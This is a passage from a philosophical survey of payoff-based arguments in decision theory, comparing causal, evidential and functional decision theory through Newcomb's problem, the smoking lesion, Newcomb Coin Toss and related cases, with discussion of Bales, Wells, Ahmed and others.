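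The argument depends on giving Omicron and its opposite equal weight, and someone who expected to meet Omicron more often would have no reason to do that. It also depends on Newcomb's problem having no mirror image. The natural candidate is a predictor who fills the box if and only if he predicts two-boxing, but FDT recommends two-boxing in that case, as CDT does, and followers of both get $1,001,000. As one commenter on the post notes, FDT's followers stop one-boxing when it earns them less. An alphabetical chooser would not adapt like this, so being good at Newcomb's problem is different from being lucky in it.

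Another commenter asks why the simulated agent should know about Omicron. If she knows that the real agent faces Newcomb's Revenge while she herself seems to face Newcomb's problem, she can infer that she is in a simulation. The author answers that a simulated agent needs to know only that she might be in one. Suppose she might be facing a small Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing gains her about $1,000, or might be a simulation whose two-boxing would earn the real agent $1 billion. An FDT agent who cares equally about both possibilities will two-box. FDT's advice in the small problem then depends on which other problems the agent thinks her answer might be used in. This makes it harder to say what counts as her behaviour "in that problem", the phrase that was supposed to separate fair problems from unfair ones.

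### Whether the definition favours FDT

Schwarz objects that the definition leaves open what it means for an outcome to depend on the agent's behaviour. CDT's defenders will count only what she can now affect. That makes Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which she can't control. EDT's defenders will include anything that her behaviour is evidence of, and by that standard Schwarz expects EDT to do better than FDT in many problems. He can vaguely see a reading that favours FDT, but he thinks it is "tailored to FDT".

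The smoking lesion problem illustrates the difficulty. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000 and smoking is worth $1,000. Suppose for simplicity that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Then smokers average $11,000 and people who abstain average $990,000, exactly the averages for two-boxers and one-boxers. Each reading of "depends" gives a different pair of answers about whether these gaps reflect what people chose:

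| What an outcome can depend on | Does the gap in Newcomb's problem count? | Does the gap in the smoking lesion problem count? |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent's act causes | No | No |
| What her act is evidence of | Yes | Yes |
| What her decision function outputs, wherever someone runs or predicts it | Yes | No |

Only the last reading supports both one-boxing and smoking, the combination FDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for this reading is that the predictor models the agent's decision and the lesion does not. But this is also their main reason for accepting FDT. A causalist who rejects it as a defense of FDT will also reject it as a basis for deciding which payoffs count.

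Their reading also makes the fairness of Newcomb's problem depend on how the predictor works. In Wells's version, the predictor looks for a neural property, E, that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. A woman who one-boxes but lacks E will find the box empty, however firmly she had settled on one-boxing. The problem is unfair if E is only a sign of how people choose, as the lesion is a sign of who smokes, because the payoff then depends on something other than her behaviour, but it is fair if finding E amounts to modelling her decision. Newcomb's problem is usually described with a predictor who is reliable by some unspecified method, so the usual description doesn't settle whether the problem is fair.

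If we ignore these difficulties and take the definition literally, it favours FDT less than Schwarz suggests. The copy game and the evil problems pay people only for what they do, and FDT's followers lose them. Yudkowsky and Soares could exclude such games by adding that a fair problem may not single out one theory's choices for punishment. But Newcomb's predictor singles out two-boxing, which is CDT's choice, and they would need to explain why that is different. They can say that Carl could get the million by predictably one-boxing, while nothing Fiona does would let her act differently from her own copy. Carl's defenders will answer that by the time he chooses, one-boxing would not get him the million either.

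## The view that payoffs cannot settle the dispute

Schwarz thinks people will read "depends on" in the definition of a fair problem in whatever way suits their own decision theory. Several philosophers suspect that any comparison of winnings in Newcomb's problem has the same trouble and convinces only people who already agree with its conclusion. Lewis, a two-boxer, called the argument over wealth a "standoff" in 1981, and Terence Horgan, an opponent of CDT, called it a "stalemate" in 1985. Adam Bales tried to explain in 2018 why they were right.

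Lewis reached his verdict with regret. He would have liked one-boxers to admit that their wealth proves nothing, but he had argued that nobody can foreseeably reward what EDT counts as irrational, which left them free to refuse.

In discussion, someone suggested a way around this. A follower of EDT facing a predictor who rewards choices that are irrational by EDT's standard might reason that she will act rationally, that there is therefore almost certainly no million for her, and that she should take both boxes. One-boxing would then be irrational, and she could foresee that the predictor rewards it. Lewis answered that someone who is still deliberating cannot already be certain what she will do. If her credence that she will one-box is zero, her credence in the million given that she one-boxes is undefined, and EDT cannot compare the two acts.

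### A richer group that chose no better

Bales begins with an argument for CDT that he thinks is bad. We tell a friend not to bother with something because it won't make a difference, so what we should do seems to depend on the difference our decisions make. If making a difference means causing something, this leads to CDT. But an evidentialist thinks that, in the sense that matters for choice, a decision makes a difference to whatever it is evidence about. The argument gives her no reason to accept the causal definition instead. Bales thinks the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for EDT has the same fault.

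To show this, he needs a test of payoff comparisons that both sides can accept. He finds one by considering a case where the richer group clearly did not choose better. People who know their own hair colour must press a button labelled "black" or one labelled "blonde":

| | Presses "black" | Presses "blonde" |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired person | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Blonde person | $0 | $100 |

Suppose there are 100 black-haired people and 100 blonde people, and 99 in each group press the button that matches their hair. Of the 100 people who press "black", 99 get $1,000,000 and one gets nothing, for an average of $990,000. Those who press "blonde" average $99. Yet it would be absurd to tell the blonde people that they should have pressed "black", since they would have got nothing.

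Bales argues that the two groups were in different situations to begin with. He proposes that comparing winnings reflects how rationally people chose only if their situations were the same except for their decisions and whatever those decisions made a difference to. The hair-colour comparison fails this test because most people who pressed "black" have black hair, and pressing a button makes no difference to anyone's hair.

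Bales calls a comparison between groups of people "fair" if it passes this test, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares apply the word to decision problems. Newcomb's problem can therefore be fair in their sense even if comparing all the one-boxers with all the two-boxers is unfair in Bales's sense.

### Two readings of "makes a difference"

One-boxers and two-boxers differ in what they choose and, usually, in what their opaque box contains. Whether comparing them is fair therefore depends on whether an agent's decision makes a difference to the contents. Causalists say it doesn't, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, while evidentialists say it does, because the decision is good evidence of what the predictor did.

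| What a decision makes a difference to | Is the hair-colour comparison fair? | Is the Newcomb comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|
| What it causally affects | No | No |
| What it is evidence about | No | Yes |

The evidential reading gives the right answer about hair only if we mean the agent's own evidence. An onlooker who saw a stranger press "black" would have good reason to think the stranger had black hair. But the stranger already knows her hair colour, so her decision gives her no new evidence about it.

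The $979,000 gap therefore counts against CDT only if we reject the causal reading, and rejecting it amounts to rejecting CDT. Causalists face the same difficulty if they compare only people whose boxes have the same contents, since an evidentialist has no reason to think this comparison is the one that matters. The same problem arises in Gallow's dialogue when Erica presses Chloe to say which comparisons are fair, and Chloe falls back on familiar formulations of causal decision theory.

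Ahmed might reject any condition like Bales's, because his argument goes directly from the known averages to advice about what to do. He would still need to explain why a blonde woman who knows the averages shouldn't press "black". The natural explanation is that she knows she is blonde and can foresee that she would get nothing. This is a good explanation, but it brings back the evidential reading because it judges the comparison by what her choice is evidence of.

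### Three crates

Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, discuss theories, such as CDT, on which what a person should do can depend on what she believes she will do. CDT has this feature because her beliefs about her own choice affect her beliefs about what a predictor has done. Hare and Hedden agree that Newcomb's problem leads to a stalemate, but they think an argument from wealth based on a different problem avoids a stalemate.

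A perfect predictor, whom Bales calls Houdini, fills three crates according to which one he expects the agent to choose. She may then take one crate. The argument depends less on the exact sums than on which crate holds more, so these would do:

| | Crate A | Crate B | Crate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini predicted A | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Houdini predicted B | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
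| Houdini predicted C | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Since Houdini is always right, people who take crate A get $1,000,000 and people who take crate C get nothing. Hare and Hedden argue that CDT nevertheless leads a rational, self-aware agent to take C.

She first compares A with B. Crate B holds more than A if Houdini predicted A, and the same amount otherwise. So B weakly dominates A, meaning that it is better in at least one state and worse in none. She concludes that she won't take A and, since Houdini never makes mistakes, that he didn't predict A. She therefore crosses out the top row of the table.

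In the two remaining rows, C weakly dominates B, because C holds more if Houdini predicted B and both crates are empty if he predicted C. She therefore becomes certain that she won't take B either. Only C is left, and Hare and Hedden assume that an agent like her will not surprise herself, so she takes C and gets nothing. They think no rational agent would do this and conclude that CDT is false.

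The last step is open to doubt. Once the agent is certain that Houdini predicted C, she is also certain that all three crates are empty. CDT's formula then gives each crate a value of zero, so it no longer recommends C over A. The only thing still favoring C is her confidence that she will take it. A causalist could also cite Lewis's point that a person who is certain what she will do has stopped deliberating, and question whether an agent who rules out A in this way is still choosing among three crates. Bales accepts, for the sake of argument, that CDT's followers end up with C.

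Even so, he and Hare and Hedden disagree about what their poverty would show. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers do better if we let the contents vary with the choice, and two-boxers do better if we hold the contents fixed, so each side can point to a comparison that it wins. With the crates, however, taking A is better than taking C by $1,000,000 if we let the contents vary. If we hold them fixed for someone who takes C, every crate is empty, so she gets nothing whatever she takes. Hare and Hedden conclude that there is no stalemate, since neither comparison favours C.

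Bales replies that CDT's defenders need only deny that someone who took C chose badly, and they can do that if C ties rather than wins. To say that she chose badly, a critic must compare her with people whose crates were full, and that comparison is fair only on the evidential reading, which causalists reject. Bales thinks the original argument failed because it relied on that reading, and this argument relies on it too.

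He is right that the crates give a convinced causalist no reason to change her mind. They might still influence someone who is unsure which reading is correct, because she could regard A as better than C on one reading and no worse on the other. But if she asks who made the most of what was available, people who took C did better on the causal reading than people who took A. A person who took A left $1,000 behind, because crate B held $1,001,000, while a person who took C left nothing behind.

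### How far the deadlock reaches

Bales's condition concerns single decisions, so we have to adapt it to compare whole theories, as Greene does. The two groups' situations would then have to match except in which theory people adopted and whatever adopting it made a difference to. If people adopted their theories before the prediction, doing so causally affected the contents of the box, so the comparison is fair even on the causal reading.

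A causalist can therefore agree that the $979,000 gap shows which theory it paid to adopt. She can still deny, as MacAskill does, that it shows which act is rational, which is the point she was disputing. If the predictor made his forecast before anyone in the comparison was born, the comparison is again unfair on the causal reading, and the deadlock returns.

Someone who has never thought about what "making a difference" means has no theory to defend, but she still can't use the averages to choose a reading of the phrase, because she needs a reading before she can decide whether the averages matter. She also has more than two to choose from, since FDT, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends, has its own notion of dependence. Even philosophers on the causal side disagree with each other. Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory, which asks what would happen if the agent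 acted in a certain way, is different from CDT and better. Gallow disagrees in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*.

She could try to choose a reading by considering other cases, such as the smoking lesion or Alice's bet on the past. If those cases convinced her, she would know what to do in Newcomb's problem without looking at anyone's winnings. She might use the average winnings to remind herself how much is at stake, but they would not help her decide.

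Bales also raises the bolder possibility that no argument can settle the matter, because making a difference is so central to rational choice. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, are more hopeful. They agree that neither side can win by citing its own formula, because the other side rejects it, so they argue from an act's actual value instead of its expected utility. An act's actual value is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent performed it. An agent facing Newcomb's problem doesn't know the actual value of either act, but she knows that the value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher, and they think this knowledge should guide her.

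This argument avoids expected utility, but it may not be neutral. Spencer and Wells, like Gibbard and Harper, hold the past fixed when they work out what would result from an act. Ahmed already thinks that what would happen if the agent acted otherwise is irrelevant, so he could say that actual value is irrelevant too.

Bales's argument has less force against a complaint that uses the causalist's own standard. Spencer and Wells describe a problem that allows one. An envelope contains $40, and two opaque boxes, A and B, contain $100 between them. The agent may take one of the three. A reliable predictor wants to frustrate her, so he has put the money where he expects her not to look:

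| | Taking box A | Taking box B | Taking the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| He predicted box A | $0 | $100 | $40 |
| He predicted box B | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| He predicted the envelope | $50 | $50 | $40 |

The two boxes hold $100 in total whatever he predicted, so their expected utilities under CDT always add up to $100. At least one box therefore has an expected utility of $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. But people who take a box usually find it empty.

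On the causal reading, it would be unfair to compare these people with those who took the envelope, because the predictor filled the boxes differently for the two groups. But we don't need that comparison, because a woman who takes box A and finds it empty would have had $40 if she had taken the envelope, even with the contents of both boxes held fixed. She could have predicted this before she chose. Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope, although they also think people should two-box in Newcomb's problem.

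CDT's defenders can answer that she would have done even better with box B. They can add that someone who takes the envelope usually passes up an extra $10, because each box then holds $50. So almost everyone in this problem could have done better with the contents held fixed, and that alone doesn't show who chose well. But a critic can make this complaint without giving up the causal reading, so the deadlock Bales found in Newcomb's problem doesn't rule it out.

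*Frustration and Delay* describes a related problem in which CDT recommends declining a free $1,000. People who follow CDT foreseeably end up $1,000 poorer than if they had accepted, and gain nothing in return.

Weatherson thinks such arguments from wealth fail because they prove too much, whereas Wells thinks his own argument against EDT, based on Newcomb Coin Toss, is sound.

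## Can a problem give followers of every theory the same opportunities?

Wells thinks an argument from wealth is sound when everyone in the comparison had the same opportunity to succeed. So he looked for a problem that meets this condition and in which EDT and CDT still disagree, and found Newcomb Coin Toss. In this problem, EDT's followers lose money on average and CDT's followers make money.

### A box that a coin fills

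A simpler problem, Coin Toss, shows what he is looking for. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 check in a box if it lands heads, or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. Whoever gets the box has to pay any invoice inside. The agent must either take the box for free or buy it for $3,000.

| | Check in the box | Invoice in the box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking it for free | $6,000 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |
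| Buying it | $3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |

Suppose an insane theory recommends buying the box in Coin Toss. Its followers will end up poorer than everyone else, but not because they had worse opportunities. In Bluecomb, the blue-eyed players got better boxes than the green-eyed ones, but in Coin Toss half the boxes contain the check regardless of who receives them. Wells concludes that the best explanation of the gap in wealth is that people who took the box for free made better decisions.

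EDT and CDT both recommend taking the box for free, so Coin Toss can't show which is better. Neither can any other problem in which everyone makes a single decision on the same evidence, their credences match the facts, and each circumstance K is just as common among people who choose one act as among people who choose another. In such a problem, P(K | A) is the same for every act A, so it equals P(K), and the formulas for EDT and CDT give identical totals.

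One alternative is to keep a problem where the theories disagree and correct the results for unequal opportunities. Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, tries this with a game in which players open a black door or a white one. A predictor who is 80% reliable has left $100 behind whichever door he expects the player not to open. Chloe proposes to judge a choice by whether someone who chose differently would have done better over the same long run of rounds, with the money placed as it was for her. But if she always opens the black door, the money is behind the white one 80% of the time. She makes $20 a round on average, and someone who always opened the white door in her place would make $80. Always opening the white door fails the test for the same reason.

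Chloe then considers opening each door half the time. The money would be behind each door equally often, so she thinks any way of choosing would earn $50 a round. Erica points out that Chloe would make only $20, because the predictor also foresees which door she will open each time. If we hold fixed where Chloe's money is and imagine another player choosing in her place, we have to suppose that the predictor is worse at predicting that player. Chloe can equalise the money only by making the players unequally predictable, and she eventually stops trying to equalise opportunities.

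Wells avoids this difficulty by letting a coin decide what is in the box. The problem must still include a predictor, or EDT and CDT would agree, but the predictor affects only what the agent learns.

### Paying not to look

EDT's followers will sometimes pay to avoid learning something. In Viewcomb, another of Wells's problems, the boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but before choosing, the agent can either look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee not to look. The predictor forecasts only whether she will take one box or two.

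A follower of CDT looks and then takes both boxes. A follower of EDT knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes, as she does when the boxes are transparent, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she pays the fee not to look, she will one-box, and the box is probably full. With a predictor who is 90% reliable, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, so EDT recommends paying anything up to $799,000 not to look. This conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that it is always rational to gather free evidence before making a decision.

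This is strange, but Wells doesn't think Viewcomb provides an argument from wealth against EDT. Even after paying a small fee, EDT's followers are much richer than CDT's. People who look and then take one box whatever they see do even better, because they get the million without paying. But Wells thinks this only means that the predictor favours them, as he favours one-boxers in the original problem.

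### The light

Newcomb Coin Toss begins like Coin Toss, with a fair coin that determines whether the box contains the check or the invoice. After the distributor has filled the box, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it. He then sets a light according to the forecast and the contents:

| | Check in the box | Invoice in the box |
|---|---|---|
| He predicted she would take it for free | Light on | He tosses a coin |
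| He predicted she would buy it | He tosses a coin | Light off |

When he tosses a coin, he turns the light on for heads and off for tails. At the first stage, the agent either looks at the light for free or pays $2,000 to decide without looking. At the second stage, she buys the box for $3,000 or takes it for free.

Wells calculates the probabilities for a predictor who is 99% reliable. They are easier to follow as numbers of people. Suppose 400 people look at the light and buy the box. The predictor was right about 396 of them. Half of those, 198 people, have the check, and his coin turns the light on for 99 of them and off for the other 99. The 198 with the invoice all see the light off. He wrongly expected the remaining four to take the box for free. Two of these have the check and see the light on. The other two have the invoice, and one sees the light on while the other sees it off.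 So 102 buyers see the light on, and 101 of them have the check.

The same method works for another 400 people who look and then take the box for free:

| | Have the check | Have the invoice | Chance of the check | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on, buying | 101 | 1 | 99% | $2,902 |
| Light on, taking it for free | 199 | 99 | 67% | $2,678 |
| Light off, buying | 99 | 199 | 33% | −$3,678 |
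| Light off, taking it for free | 1 | 101 | 1% | −$3,902 |

Wells rounds the payoffs to $2,900, $2,700, −$3,700 and −$3,900. EDT's formula also gives these values to the acts once the agent has seen the light, so EDT recommends buying the box whether the light is on or off.

When the light is on, buying is a sign that the predictor expected her to buy, and in that case he would have turned it on only if the box contained the check. When the light is off, taking the box for free is a sign that he expected her to do so, and in that case he would have left the light off only if the box contained the invoice. Buying is therefore good news in both cases, and under EDT that news is worth slightly more than the $3,000 price.

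The 400 buyers average −$2,000 and the 400 people who took the box for free average $1,000, even though buyers do better both among people who saw the light on and among people who saw it off. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because only 102 of the buyers saw the light on, compared with 298 of the others, and people who see the light on usually have the check.

CDT recommends taking the box for free whatever the light shows. If x is the agent's credence that the box contains the check, buying has an expected utility of 10,000x − 7,000 and taking it for free has an expected utility of 10,000x − 4,000, so taking it for free is better by $3,000 for any x.

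### Why the evidentialist pays

Before anyone looks at the light, a decision to buy is no evidence of how the coin landed. The chance of a check is 50% given either act, so at this point buying is worth −$2,000 and taking the box for free is worth $1,000 under both EDT and CDT. Eva, who follows EDT, therefore hopes to take it for free. But she is what Wells calls reflective, meaning that she expects to follow EDT at the second stage as well. So she knows that if she looks, she will buy the box.

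Looking is therefore worth −$2,000 to her. If she pays the $2,000 fee, she will take the box for free, for a total worth $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000, so she pays. Casey, who follows CDT, expects to take the box for free whether or not she looks, so she keeps her $2,000 and averages $1,000.

Eva and Casey get equally good boxes, since half of each woman's boxes contain the check. Both take the box for free, but Eva always ends up $2,000 poorer than Casey would with the same box. Wells argues that the best explanation is that CDT gives rational advice in this problem and EDT does not. Two-boxers can now object that their critics end up poorer in a fair game.

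He needs the fee because evidentialists already have a reply to cases where everyone has to look at the light. EDT's followers would do even worse in such a case, since they would always buy the box and average −$2,000. But as Schwarz reports, Ahmed compares people's winnings only when they had the same information at the time of choice, and among people who have seen the same light, buyers do better. The fee makes Eva lose money before she has seen anything.

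The same reply defeats Frank Arntzenius's baseball bets, an earlier attempt to describe a case where EDT's followers end up poorer. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. EDT then always recommends betting on the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose. EDT's followers lose 70 cents a game on average, while people who bet on the Yankees gain 70 cents. But among bettors who have heard the same forecast, those who bet on the Red Sox do better, and EDT doesn't recommend the Red Sox to anyone who hasn't heard a forecast.

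Wells tried adding a fee here too, which silences the predictor for the whole series. Eva pays it so that she will bet on the Yankees. But Casey also pays it, which is a problem for the argument. If the predictor tells Casey that she will lose, and she expects to bet on the Yankees, she must conclude that the Red Sox will win. CDT then recommends betting on the Red Sox, but if she expects to do that, it recommends betting on the Yankees. She can be sure of betting on the Yankees every time only if she silences the predictor. In Newcomb Coin Toss, taking the box for free is $3,000 better whatever the box contains, so CDT's recommendation doesn't depend on what she expects to do.

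Newcomb Coin Toss does not refute Lewis's argument that nobody can foreseeably reward what EDT counts as irrational. No single choice in the problem rewards an option that is irrational under EDT, given what the agent knows and expects at the time. Eva loses money because the value EDT assigns to buying the box changes when she looks at the light.

### If Eva could bind herself

An evidentialist may object that Eva loses money only because she can't commit in advance. If she could choose "look, then take the box for free" as a single option, EDT would recommend it, and she would do as well as Casey.

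Wells agrees and describes a version in which Eva can. She writes her decision for each stage on a card, gives it to a proxy, and watches from a soundproof glass cell while he carries out her instructions. But Wells's argument is about the version without a proxy. Following the philosopher John Pollock, he holds that an act is an option for an agent only if she is certain she would do it if she tried. Eva has strong evidence that at the second stage she will do whatever then seems rational to her, so she can't be certain she would take the box for free after looking.

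The evidentialist can accept this and still deny that it counts against EDT. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took a similar position in 2004 about problems such as Satan's Apple, where Eve loses Eden by accepting each piece she is offered. They thought such cases show how useful it is to be able to bind oneself, not that standard decision theory is wrong. Meacham turns this into the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves is not a mark against a theory.

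To avoid the loss, someone who always does what a decision theory recommends needs an extra option that takes the later decision out of her hands. Willpower is not enough because, as Meacham points out, she will give up a plan as soon as the theory recommends doing so.

Wells rejects the Binding Principle because an agent with extra options faces a different decision problem, and good results in one problem do not excuse bad results in another. He also thinks Eva's inability to bind herself doesn't explain why she does worse than Casey, since Casey can't bind herself either. An evidentialist could correctly reply that Eva needs this ability and Casey doesn't. But Eva needs it only because she will follow EDT at the second stage, so the explanation is still the difference between their theories.

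The principle also excuses too much as it stands. Meacham credits Elga with the example of a rule under which people should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't. The rule has terrible results only for people who can't bind themselves, but that doesn't make it a good rule. Restricting the principle to theories whose advice depends only on the agent's credences, utilities and options would exclude Elga's rule, but it wouldn't answer Wells's objection that two different problems are involved.

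Wells finds a weaker principle, also from Meacham, more plausible. Under this principle, a bad result that no decision theory can avoid without binding should not count against any particular theory. This does not help EDT here, because CDT avoids the loss without binding. Wells adds that, by EDT's own standard, Eva should use the first stage to make sure she follows CDT at the second, if she can. People can sensibly arrange not to follow their own theory if they expect to become irrational, lose information or change their values, but Eva expects none of these things.

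This reply can also be used against CDT. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a buyer who may buy one of two boxes for $1 on Tuesday, or neither. On Sunday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. At least one box must contain money, so the buyer's credences that each box is full add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or higher. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so under CDT he should buy a box. But whichever box he buys will contain the $3 only 25% of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average.

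On Monday the seller offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A buyer who follows CDT knows that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. Like Eva, he pays to protect himself from his own later decision. A buyer who follows EDT refuses both offers without having to bind himself, and loses nothing. Wells's weaker principle therefore does not defend CDT in this case.

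The seller fills the boxes according to her predictions, so they don't give everyone the equal opportunities that Wells requires. But the buyer's loss doesn't depend on comparing him with luckier people, because he would have kept his 20 cents by refusing both offers, whatever the boxes contained. Similarly, Eva would have kept her $2,000 by looking at the light and then taking the box for free.

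Oesterheld and Conitzer distinguish acceptable from unacceptable changes of mind. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT would commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines him but two-boxes afterwards, and he can explain that he no longer has any influence over what is in the box. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. Eva could say that seeing the light changes what her purchase is evidence of. That would explain why she changes her mind, but she would still be $2,000 poorer for having paid to prevent the change.

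### Ahmed's answer

Ahmed had already used Frankfurt's cases about what a person could have done to question the opportunity defence. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), he replies that Wells has not presented a decision problem in which EDT's followers have the same opportunities as CDT's but end up poorer. He argues that Wells's example could give rise to four different decision problems. In each, EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's, though they typically also have better opportunities. Ahmed adds that in another case the two groups have the same opportunities to make money and CDT's followers do worse.

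The table of payoffs shows how EDT's followers can do better while also having better opportunities. Among people who looked and saw the light on, EDT's followers buy the box and average $2,902, while CDT's followers take it for free and average $2,678. But 99% of these EDT followers had the check, compared with 67% of the CDT followers. Among people who saw the light off, EDT's followers lose less and again have the check more often. Anyone who has paid not to look takes the box for free on either theory, so the two groups do equally well from that point.

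If EDT's followers have better opportunities in a problem, Wells would not accept their higher winnings as evidence for EDT. Ahmed's first two claims therefore defend EDT but do not argue against CDT. His third claim is more ambitious, because if he is right about the other case, someone who accepts Wells's standard would have to count wealth against both theories.

The first stage is harder for Ahmed, because that is where Eva pays $2,000 and Casey doesn't. Weatherson explains Ahmed's answer as follows. Eva knows that she will follow EDT at the second stage, and Casey knows that she will follow CDT. They have different evidence about what will happen later, and it bears on what they should do now, so comparing them is not comparing like with like. Their first-stage options have these average results:

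| | Eva | Casey |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Paying not to look | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

Each woman takes the better of her two options. Weatherson notes that a follower of CDT who expected to switch to EDT before the second stage would pay the fee too. So Eva's payment doesn't show that EDT gave her bad advice about whether to pay.

This argument uses the opportunity defence again, this time for an evidentialist. At the first stage, Eva can't change the fact that she would buy the box if she looked, so that fact is part of her circumstance. She and Casey are therefore in different circumstances, even though the coin affects them in the same way.

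Wells could reply that nobody else has limited Eva's options in Newcomb Coin Toss. Her position there is poor only because of what EDT will tell her to do next, and she envies Casey because of the decisions Casey makes. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, Casey envies Eva because the predictor favours her.

That is a fair point, but it means the loss comes from the second stage, where the old dispute over whom to compare returns. Buyers do better than non-buyers who saw the same light, but $3,000 worse than non-buyers whose boxes have the same contents. Ahmed would make the first comparison. Schwarz would make the second, because he thinks people face the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same. Wells gets a comparison with equal boxes and a clear loser only by taking the two stages together, so his argument judges what EDT recommends over a whole sequence, not in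 any one decision.

### What would have to be the same

Weatherson doubts that Ahmed can afford to object to differences in what the agents believe about themselves. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT expects to two-box and therefore thinks the opaque box is empty, while a follower of EDT expects to one-box and thinks it is full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the argument from the wealth of one-boxers fails in the very problem it was designed for. (Weatherson has also devised a signalling game meant to avoid Ahmed's complaint altogether.)

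An evidentialist can answer that the two differences are not alike. In Newcomb's problem, the two agents agree about the expected winnings given each act. They disagree about what is in the box only because they expect to choose differently, and someone who is still deliberating can set that expectation aside. At the first stage of Newcomb Coin Toss, Eva and Casey disagree about the expected winnings given the same act. Eva expects to lose $2,000 if she looks, while Casey expects to make $1,000 if she looks.

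This distinction does separate the two problems, but a causalist has little reason to think that it separates fair comparisons from unfair ones. What an agent expects given an act is V(A), so this standard is EDT's own. If having the same opportunities means assigning the same V(A) to each act, and those values are accurate, then at any single decision EDT's followers must do at least as well on average as anyone else with the same opportunities. No problem with one decision could then count against EDT. Wells's requirement that the boxes be equally good leads to a different result:

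| What the agents must have in common | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb Coin Toss, first stage |
|---|---|---|
| The same chance that the box contains the larger prize | No | Yes |
| The same average winnings expected from each act | Yes | No |
| The same beliefs about what they will do | No | No |

The last requirement is strict enough to rule out both arguments from wealth. We could meet it at the first stage of Newcomb Coin Toss by supposing that Eva, like Casey, expects to take the box for free after looking. She would then see no reason to pay the fee. But once she saw the light, she would follow EDT and buy the box, averaging −$2,000 instead of −$1,000. The women would start with the same beliefs, and the gap between their average payoffs would grow to $3,000. However, Eva's belief about herself would be false, and an evidentialist could blame that for the extra loss.

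## Do the agents' beliefs and abilities match the problem they face?

If Eva wrongly expects to follow CDT once she has seen the light, that belief causes part of her loss. A decision theory gives advice based on whatever the agent believes, so a misinformed person can follow sensible advice and still end up poor. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who thinks she is playing checkers when the game is chess. Her results would reveal little about how well she makes decisions.

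False beliefs can also cost an agent money in Newcomb's problem. Gallow points out that EDT's advice there, unlike CDT's, depends on whether the agent thinks the predictor can foresee her choice. A follower of EDT who wrongly thinks she is unpredictable will take both boxes. With a 99% reliable predictor, such agents average $11,000, while EDT followers who know they are predictable average $990,000.

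We can correct for that loss by supposing that every player knows how reliable the predictor is. A similar correction is harder in the smoking lesion problem, because what an agent should believe there depends on what people like her do.

### A population in which nobody smokes

Take the same figures as before: 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of other people get cancer, avoiding it is worth $1,000,000, and smoking is worth $1,000. Suppose also that half the population has the lesion and that anyone would get the $1,000 from smoking. The average payoffs are:

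| | People with the lesion | People without it | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone smokes | $11,000 | $991,000 | $501,000 |
| Everyone abstains | $10,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |

Followers of CDT smoke, while followers of EDT abstain if they believe that smokers usually have the lesion and nonsmokers usually don't. Those who abstain end up $1,000 poorer on average, and critics count this against EDT.

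But their belief may be false. Someone who thinks that everyone with the lesion smokes, and that nobody else does, expects $990,000 if she abstains. If her whole population follows EDT and shares this belief, they all abstain. Half of them have the lesion anyway, so abstaining is not evidence that someone lacks it, and they average $500,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that Eve, their follower of EDT, has false beliefs. To make those beliefs true, they would have to place her among people who choose differently and keep her from knowing this or her own desires. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem, but elsewhere in the paper they cite Eve's abstaining as evidence that EDT is irrational. If her beliefs about the problem are false, her $1,000 loss is poor evidence for FDT.

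Their objection also depends on nobody smoking at all. Suppose a few followers of EDT give in to an urge to smoke, and only people with the lesion have the urge. Then every smoker has the lesion, so smoking really is evidence of it. If Eve knows this, she correctly expects about $500,000 from abstaining and $11,000 from smoking, so she abstains. EDT costs her $1,000 even though her beliefs are accurate. If the few smokers had instead smoked for reasons unrelated to the lesion, smoking would not be evidence of it, so EDT would recommend smoking and Eve would get the extra $1,000.

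### Correcting the beliefs

Greene leaves the problem unchanged and designs the experiment to match the agent's causal beliefs. His agent, Susan, believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so in the experiment a process independent of both gives the lesion to some percentage of people. Abstaining then loses $1,000 whether he tests acts or decision theories.

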